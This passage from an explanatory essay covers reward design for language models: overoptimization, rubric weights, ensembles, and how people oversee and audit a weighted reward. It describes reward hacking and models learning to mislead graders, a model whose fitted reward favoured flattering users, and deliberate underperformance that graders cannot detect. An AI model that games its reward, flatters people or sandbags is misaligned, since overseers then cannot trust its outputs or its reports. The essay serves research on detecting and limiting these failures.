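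A system that imitates the best answers in a fixed pool has little chance to find new ways to mislead the grader, so the study doesn't show what these weights would do under longer reinforcement learning. Gaebler and colleagues included many items they did not plan to adjust, such as accuracy and clarity. They warn that without these items, changing one weight could shift unmeasured behaviour in uncontrolled ways.

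### Limits on drift

Developers often deduct points for moving too far from the starting model. In the 2022 experiments, this KL penalty let the system reach a higher score on the learned reward at a given divergence, but brought no measurable gain in the gold score. The penalty can keep a system from going past the point where the gold score peaks, but so can stopping training earlier. Fluri and colleagues prove that even with this kind of penalty, a low average error in the learned reward doesn't guarantee good behaviour. A small change in a system's overall probabilities can include a large change in how often a rare behaviour occurs.

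Aouad and colleagues' formula suggests how far to optimize for a given amount of data, but it requires an estimate of how many answers the comparisons provide information about. Mahmoud and colleagues propose collecting the system's answers when it is shown the rubric, then measuring how much less likely it would be to give those answers without seeing the rubric. This gap shrinks as the system learns to satisfy the rubric. With the weak grader, the gap stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the point at which the three checkers' scores peaked, while the training score kept rising to the end. This method of deciding when to stop takes little extra work, but it can't detect faults in the rubric, since a system can learn a bad rubric thoroughly.

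Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a different limit, which forbids any change in the qualities that the reward leaves out. Every gain in the reward is then a real gain. In the website example, however, diversity and well-being already use up nearly all the attention, so holding them at 7 leaves no room for improvement. A developer would also have to measure these qualities to keep them constant, but they were left out because they are hard to measure.

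### Refreshed rewards

Another remedy is to change the reward as the system changes. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a reward that always covers the qualities people currently care about most will bring steady improvement, provided that the system wastes nothing and people update the reward often enough. If each update pairs the quality most worth increasing with the one that can best be reduced, and holds the rest constant, the system reaches the best possible state. The website would need only two updates, one that trades revenue against diversity to bring both to 5 and one that does the same for engagement and well-being, for a total of 20. But the designers would again need to measure all four qualities.

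*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the idea to learned rewards. The method starts with a flawed reward, and people compare a trusted system's behaviour with that of a system optimized for the current reward. The comparisons therefore cover the behaviour that the reward encourages, which an older dataset may lack. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, the total loss during this process is at most a constant factor worse than with an earlier method that chooses the most informative comparisons.

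There is less evidence about rubrics. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that rubrics that change during training and items that penalize bad behaviour can both reduce reward hacking. Mahmoud and colleagues list the same two measures as next steps.

### Several rewards at once

Shi and Knox suggest using varied measures of the same goal, so that a system can raise all of them only by doing roughly what people want. They have not tested this. A related method for learned rewards is to train several reward models and use the lowest score. If three models each overrate 1% of answers and their errors are independent, only one answer in a million will be overrated by all three.

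Thomas Coste and colleagues reported in 2023 that combining reward models cautiously almost eliminated overoptimization when they picked the best of many answers. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found in the same year that such combinations reduce overoptimization but don't eliminate it, because reward models often share the same mistakes. For example, if the people who compared answers preferred longer ones, all the reward models may learn to prefer them too. Combining models that differed from the start of pretraining worked better than combining models that differed only in the final stage of training.

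## How people can oversee a weighted reward

Comparing reward models won't reveal a mistake they all share, so a person has to check the reward independently. People disagree about how much control that person should have over the formula.

### Who has the last word

One view, which Dawes came close to holding, is that the formula should decide and people should rarely be able to overrule it. In 1979 he knew of four universities that used a weighted sum to select applicants, but all four used it only for a first screening and let people make the final choice. A veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor gave up Goldberg's formula for telling psychosis from neurosis because it made obvious errors, although Dawes knew of no clinician who did better. To know which to trust, the hospital would have had to count the clinicians' errors too. Studies of overrides support Dawes, since 90% of the bail judges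 Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than the score they overruled.

A formula can also be easier to defend. In 1970, Dawes proposed a points system for dividing fellowship cuts among departments at the University of Oregon. He was told that nobody can systematize human judgment. Six months later the committee adopted such a system, after realizing it could not justify cuts based on intuition.

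Others would have people make the final decision. A person can notice a broken leg or a faulty input, as the hotline staff in Allegheny County did, and can answer to those affected by the decision. In AI training, however, nobody can approve every score. Spending two minutes on each of the 25,600 answers from the short training run in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* would take 853 hours. People would therefore have to exercise control by approving the reward before training, stopping the run or rejecting the finished system. The studies of judges and managers are weaker evidence against this kind of control, because they tested people who overruled a formula one case at a time rather than changed the formula itself.

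A third option is for people to choose and define the cues and for a formula to add them up, since people are better at choosing cues than at combining them. Someone who notices a fact missing from the formula can record it as a new cue, so that it counts in every later case. Adding a cue is too slow for an emergency, so people would still need a way to stop the system.

### The Denver bullets

The dispute over police bullets in Denver shows how such a division can work. Supporters of hollow-point bullets, which flatten on impact, said they were less likely to ricochet. The American Civil Liberties Union and other opponents called them outlawed "dum-dum" bullets. Both sides argued about particular bullets and looked for ballistics experts who would support their position. As a result, officials acted as amateur ballistics experts while the experts in effect made policy.

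Hammond and Adelman separated the two jobs. The officials named three things that mattered: the chance that someone hit in the torso could not shoot back, the chance of serious injury and the chance of harm to bystanders. The ballistics experts then rated each bullet on all three. Their ratings showed that a bullet could have more stopping power without being more harmful. Stopping power depended largely on the width of the entry wound, while injury and danger to bystanders depended on how far the bullet penetrated.

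Equal weights then settled the dispute. The winning bullet was better than the old one and less likely to cause injury than the one the police had recommended.

People don't always need to agree on exact weights. Suppose bullet A scores 70 for stopping power and 40 for safety, while bullet B scores 50 and 65. If stopping power has a weight of w and safety has a weight of 1 − w, A's total is 40 + 30w and B's is 65 − 15w. A scores higher only if w is above 25/45, or about .56. An official who favours a w of .2 and one who favours .5 can therefore both accept B.

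Equal weights were less neutral than they seem, however, because the choice of cues had already partly determined how much each concern counted. The ratings for injury and for danger to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated, so including both gave harm about twice the influence of stopping power. If the officials had listed harm as a single concern, it would have counted the same as stopping power.

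Officials may also not want this kind of help. When researchers later offered similar help to a task force on Denver's air quality, the planning agency's staff declined because they thought it might prolong the process and take time from other work.

### A constitution turned into weights

Gaebler and colleagues divided the work in a similar way for language models. They took the goals for their 329 rubric items from Anthropic's constitution for Claude.

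Claude Opus 4.7 broke the constitution into items, each with a definition, a scale and a quotation from the text. The researchers then used language models to find and revise items that graders applied inconsistently. They also split items that mixed different behaviours. For example, they split "political balance" into one item for how fully an answer develops left-leaning arguments and another for right-leaning arguments, because a single score could not distinguish an answer that presents both sides from one that presents neither. About 60% of the final items were about avoiding harm or being helpful.

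The researchers had Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B each score a set of candidate answers on the items. Each model then read the whole constitution and ranked the same answers by picking the best, then the best of the rest, and so on. The researchers looked for the weights that made these rankings most probable, using an extension of the Bradley-Terry formula to more than two answers. If three answers score 2, 1 and 0, the chance that the model picks the first is e²/(e² + e¹ + e⁰), or about .67. The chance that it then picks the second over the third is about .73, so the whole ranking has a probability of about .49.

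Many of the 329 behaviours rarely came up in the test questions, so the researchers kept only the 89 that varied enough between answers or that they planned to adjust. They then trained the models with adjusted weights.

To change a model's political lean, researchers raised the weight on conservative arguments and lowered the weight on liberal ones by the same amount. A separate language model judged which side would like the resulting answers more. The researchers kept seven topics out of training, including abortion and guns. The trained models covered about as wide a political range as existing models do.

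To make the models more helpful, the researchers raised the weights on four helpfulness items and left the weights on the harm items unchanged. They tested this on requests where the more helpful of two answers was also less safe. Harm rose along with helpfulness, so the weights let a developer choose a balance between the two but did not remove the tradeoff. The political and helpfulness adjustments were mostly independent. Changing political lean had little effect on harmfulness, but rewarding helpfulness made some models more liberal, especially a strongly conservative version of Gemma.

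In the flattery test, the models rated a piece of work after the user had said they liked or disliked it. Gemma's fitted weight on flattery was positive, although the constitution discourages flattery. Qwen's was close to zero and GPT-OSS's was negative. Penalizing flattery made all three models' ratings depend much less on the user's opinion. This worked for poems and mathematical solutions, which were in the training data, and for arguments, which were not. The researchers also penalized answers that moved away from the user's opinion, since a model could otherwise avoid the first penalty by contradicting people. The user's opinion still had some effect, partly because of grading errors. If a grader mistakenly gives the more flattering of two answers a lower flattery score, a large penalty favours that answer.

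In the last test, the models recommended one of two occupations to a person with a woman's or a man's name. Women held at least 90% of the jobs in one and at most 10% in the other. The researchers corrupted the preference data by reversing some or all of the choices that went against the stereotype. Ordinary reward models passed this bias on to the models trained with them, whose film recommendations also became more stereotyped. With the rubric reward, the share of stereotyped recommendations hardly changed.

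The rubric resisted the bias because none of its items could represent it. One item measured whether a model treated men and women differently, but not who got which job, so no weight on that item could reward the stereotype. The comparison somewhat favoured the rubric, because the researchers fitted its weights to 200 corrupted pairs along with uncorrupted rankings from the other tests, but trained the ordinary reward models on 400 pairs from the corrupted data alone. The same restriction also prevents a rubric from learning a good preference that none of its items can represent.

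### What the weights reveal

Someone who reads these weights can see which items raise or lower the reward and trace any answer's total back to its parts. The researchers found Gemma's reward for flattery this way, and it would have been much harder to find in an ordinary reward model.

People can't learn anything from the weights about the other 240 items, which in effect counted for zero. This gap is serious because the fitted weights can't show how the reward would treat a rare disaster. To be selected, an item had to vary at least as much as a yes-or-no item that gets a "yes" in 10% of answers. A behaviour that appeared in only 5% of answers in each test would not have qualified, however dangerous it was, unless the researchers had planned to adjust it.

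Weights can also be misleading when items overlap. If two items always get the same score, weights of 1 and 1 produce exactly the same rewards as weights of 3 and −1. Someone reading the second pair might conclude that the reward discourages the behaviour with the negative weight. To check, an overseer would have to compare answers that differ in that behaviour and little else.

People also can't tell from a weight what the grader measured. An early version of the flattery item looked for features such as praise, so a penalty on it could have discouraged deserved praise. In the final version, the grader compares the model's answer with a new answer to the same request with the user's opinion removed from the request. The item could have had the same name and weight in both versions, but the reward would have encouraged different behaviour. Gemma, the model being trained, also did the grading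 and the ranking. If it fails to recognize some kind of harm, neither its item scores nor its rankings will show the problem.

### Predictions first, tradeoffs afterwards

Gaebler and colleagues set their priorities before training. For predictions, it may be better to apply priorities after training, as Autor, Caplin and colleagues found in experiments with chest X-rays and photographs (*Misaligned by Design*, 2025).

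Missing a case of pneumonia is much worse than raising a false alarm. Engineers often build this tradeoff into training, for instance by making errors on pneumonia cases count 99 times as much. The researchers compared that approach with a network trained without the tradeoff, whose predictions they adjusted later. In the simplest case, with only two possible diagnoses, a probability of pneumonia q becomes

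99q / (99q + 1 − q)

A patient with a 1% chance of pneumonia gets 0.5, so the adjusted rule flags anyone whose risk is above 1%.

The researchers judged both networks by the measure that counts the chosen category 99 times as much. The first network had trained to do well on exactly this measure, but it did worse in every case (lower is better):

| Category given extra weight | Tradeoff in training | Tradeoff afterwards | Reduction in error |
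|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% |
| Abnormal material in the lung | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% |
| Photographs of cats | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% |
| Photographs of maple trees | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% |

Each figure is an average of five training runs. The effect on the final diagnoses was smaller. They improved by 5.8% for pneumonia and 2.3% for collapsed lungs on a measure that uses the same weights, and did not change for the other two conditions. The tradeoff still had to be applied at some stage, since a network whose predictions ignored it did worse than one trained with it.

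Autor and colleagues explain the result by separating learning how likely each diagnosis is from choosing a prediction. The 99-to-1 weighting gives the network the right incentive for choosing but can weaken its incentive to learn. Under this weighting, the ideal prediction is .92 for a patient with a 10% risk and .999 for one with a 90% risk. The network gains little by telling these patients apart, so it may not learn the features that distinguish them. This explanation is less certain than the result, because the weighting also strengthens the incentive to distinguish between very small risks. The researchers accept that the weighting might help when the early learning is easy.

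Keeping the tradeoff out of training also separates facts from values. Doctors can check the estimated risk of pneumonia against patients' records, but the 99-to-1 ratio is a judgment about how bad each error is. If a hospital lowers the ratio to 19 to 1, the threshold rises from 1% to 5% and nobody has to retrain the network. The Denver argument fits the claim in a 1992 article, *Making Better use of Scientific Knowledge*, that failing to separate facts from values wastes knowledge and causes unnecessary disputes.

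Keeping the two apart is harder when training a language model. Gaebler and colleagues scored the candidate answers once and reused those scores with every set of weights, but they had to train a new model for each set. A developer could instead have one model write several answers and use adjustable weights to pick the best, which takes more computing each time. Autor and colleagues studied only classification, so their results don't show which approach would work better.

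The separation is also never complete. Somebody has to decide which injuries count as serious, or how sure a radiologist must be before labelling an X-ray as pneumonia. These decisions put value judgments into the data, so an overseer has to read the definitions as well as the weights.

### Why people give up on formulas

A formula can't help if people stop using it after its first bad mistake. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's, and paid them based on how accurate the chosen forecasts were. In some experiments, the forecasts were about how well business students would do. People who had seen the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the person. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

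Dawes thought people reject formulas partly because they want the future to be predictable. A dean once dismissed a formula whose predictions correlated .4 with later ratings, compared with .2 for the admissions committee's, saying "twice nothing is nothing." Anyone could see the formula's low validity, while experts rarely measure their own. Experts' mistakes can also stay hidden when the experts cause the outcomes they predicted, as the typhoid doctor did.

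It can be reasonable to lose confidence in a formula after an error, because a very silly error can reveal a missing cue. Anyone who sees the formula predict that Professor Glotz will go to the movies despite his broken leg learns that it ignores injuries. That is a reason to add the cue or allow an exception, but it does not show that people would make fewer errors than the formula overall.

Dietvorst and colleagues found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018) that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, and that their own forecasts became more accurate as a result. Tight limits on the adjustments made little difference to how many people accepted the model. Overseers could similarly be allowed to change a reward's weights within a narrow range, which should reduce accuracy only slightly where the flat maximum holds. However, having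 some control over a reward may also make people too comfortable with a bad one.

### Checks on a weighted reward

An overseer can count how often people are right when they override the formula, as Meehl proposed for experts. The formula's recommendation, the person's decision and the reason for it should be recorded before anyone knows the outcome. If someone is right in 60% of their disagreements with a yes-or-no formula, it takes about 150 disagreements to have an 80% chance of showing that they are not guessing. For a reward model, the disagreements can be pairs of answers that a person thinks it ranks wrongly, checked later against test results or an expert's review. Reasons that recur are good candidates for new items in the formula.

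The overseer can use equal weights as a baseline for judging fitted weights. This means keeping the same items, directions and grader scores, standardizing the scores, giving every item the same weight, and comparing the result with the fitted reward on new cases. If the fitted weights do no better, there is little reason to trust their exact values. If they do much better, the overseer should find out which items are responsible and read the pairs of answers that the two rewards rank differently. Gaebler and colleagues fitted 89 weights to about 800 rankings, or about nine per weight. That is fewer than the 15 to 20 cases per cue that Dawes thought necessary, although each ranking covered two to nine answers and so held more information than a single outcome. Comparing their weights with equal weights would show whether the fitting helped.

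The sign of a weight is easier to check than its exact size, and a wrong sign usually does more damage. Someone should write down whether each item ought to raise or lower the reward before seeing the fitted weights. Gaebler and colleagues also fitted a version in which good behaviour could not get a negative weight or bad behaviour a positive one, and the results were similar. But this rule can hide a problem in the data. If the rankings favour flattery, for example, the rule may set flattery's weight to zero, which leaves flattery unpenalised. It is therefore better to fit the weights without the rule first, investigate any unexpected signs and then decide whether to impose it.

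Missing items are the hardest to find because they don't appear in the list of weights. People or models can compare answers without the rubric, and the overseer can look for cases where their judgments differ from the reward. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment, this exposed a decline in quality that the rubric had missed. For items that were written but never weighted, the overseer can create the rare situations in which they apply. Five pairs of test answers for each of the 240 items would make 1,200 pairs, each with one answer that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't. The reward should be higher for the right answer in each pair.

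Some behaviour can't become a rubric item. Gaebler and colleagues left out deliberate underperformance because a grader can't recognize it in a single answer without knowing how well the model could have done. An overseer worried about it needs a separate test of what the model can do.
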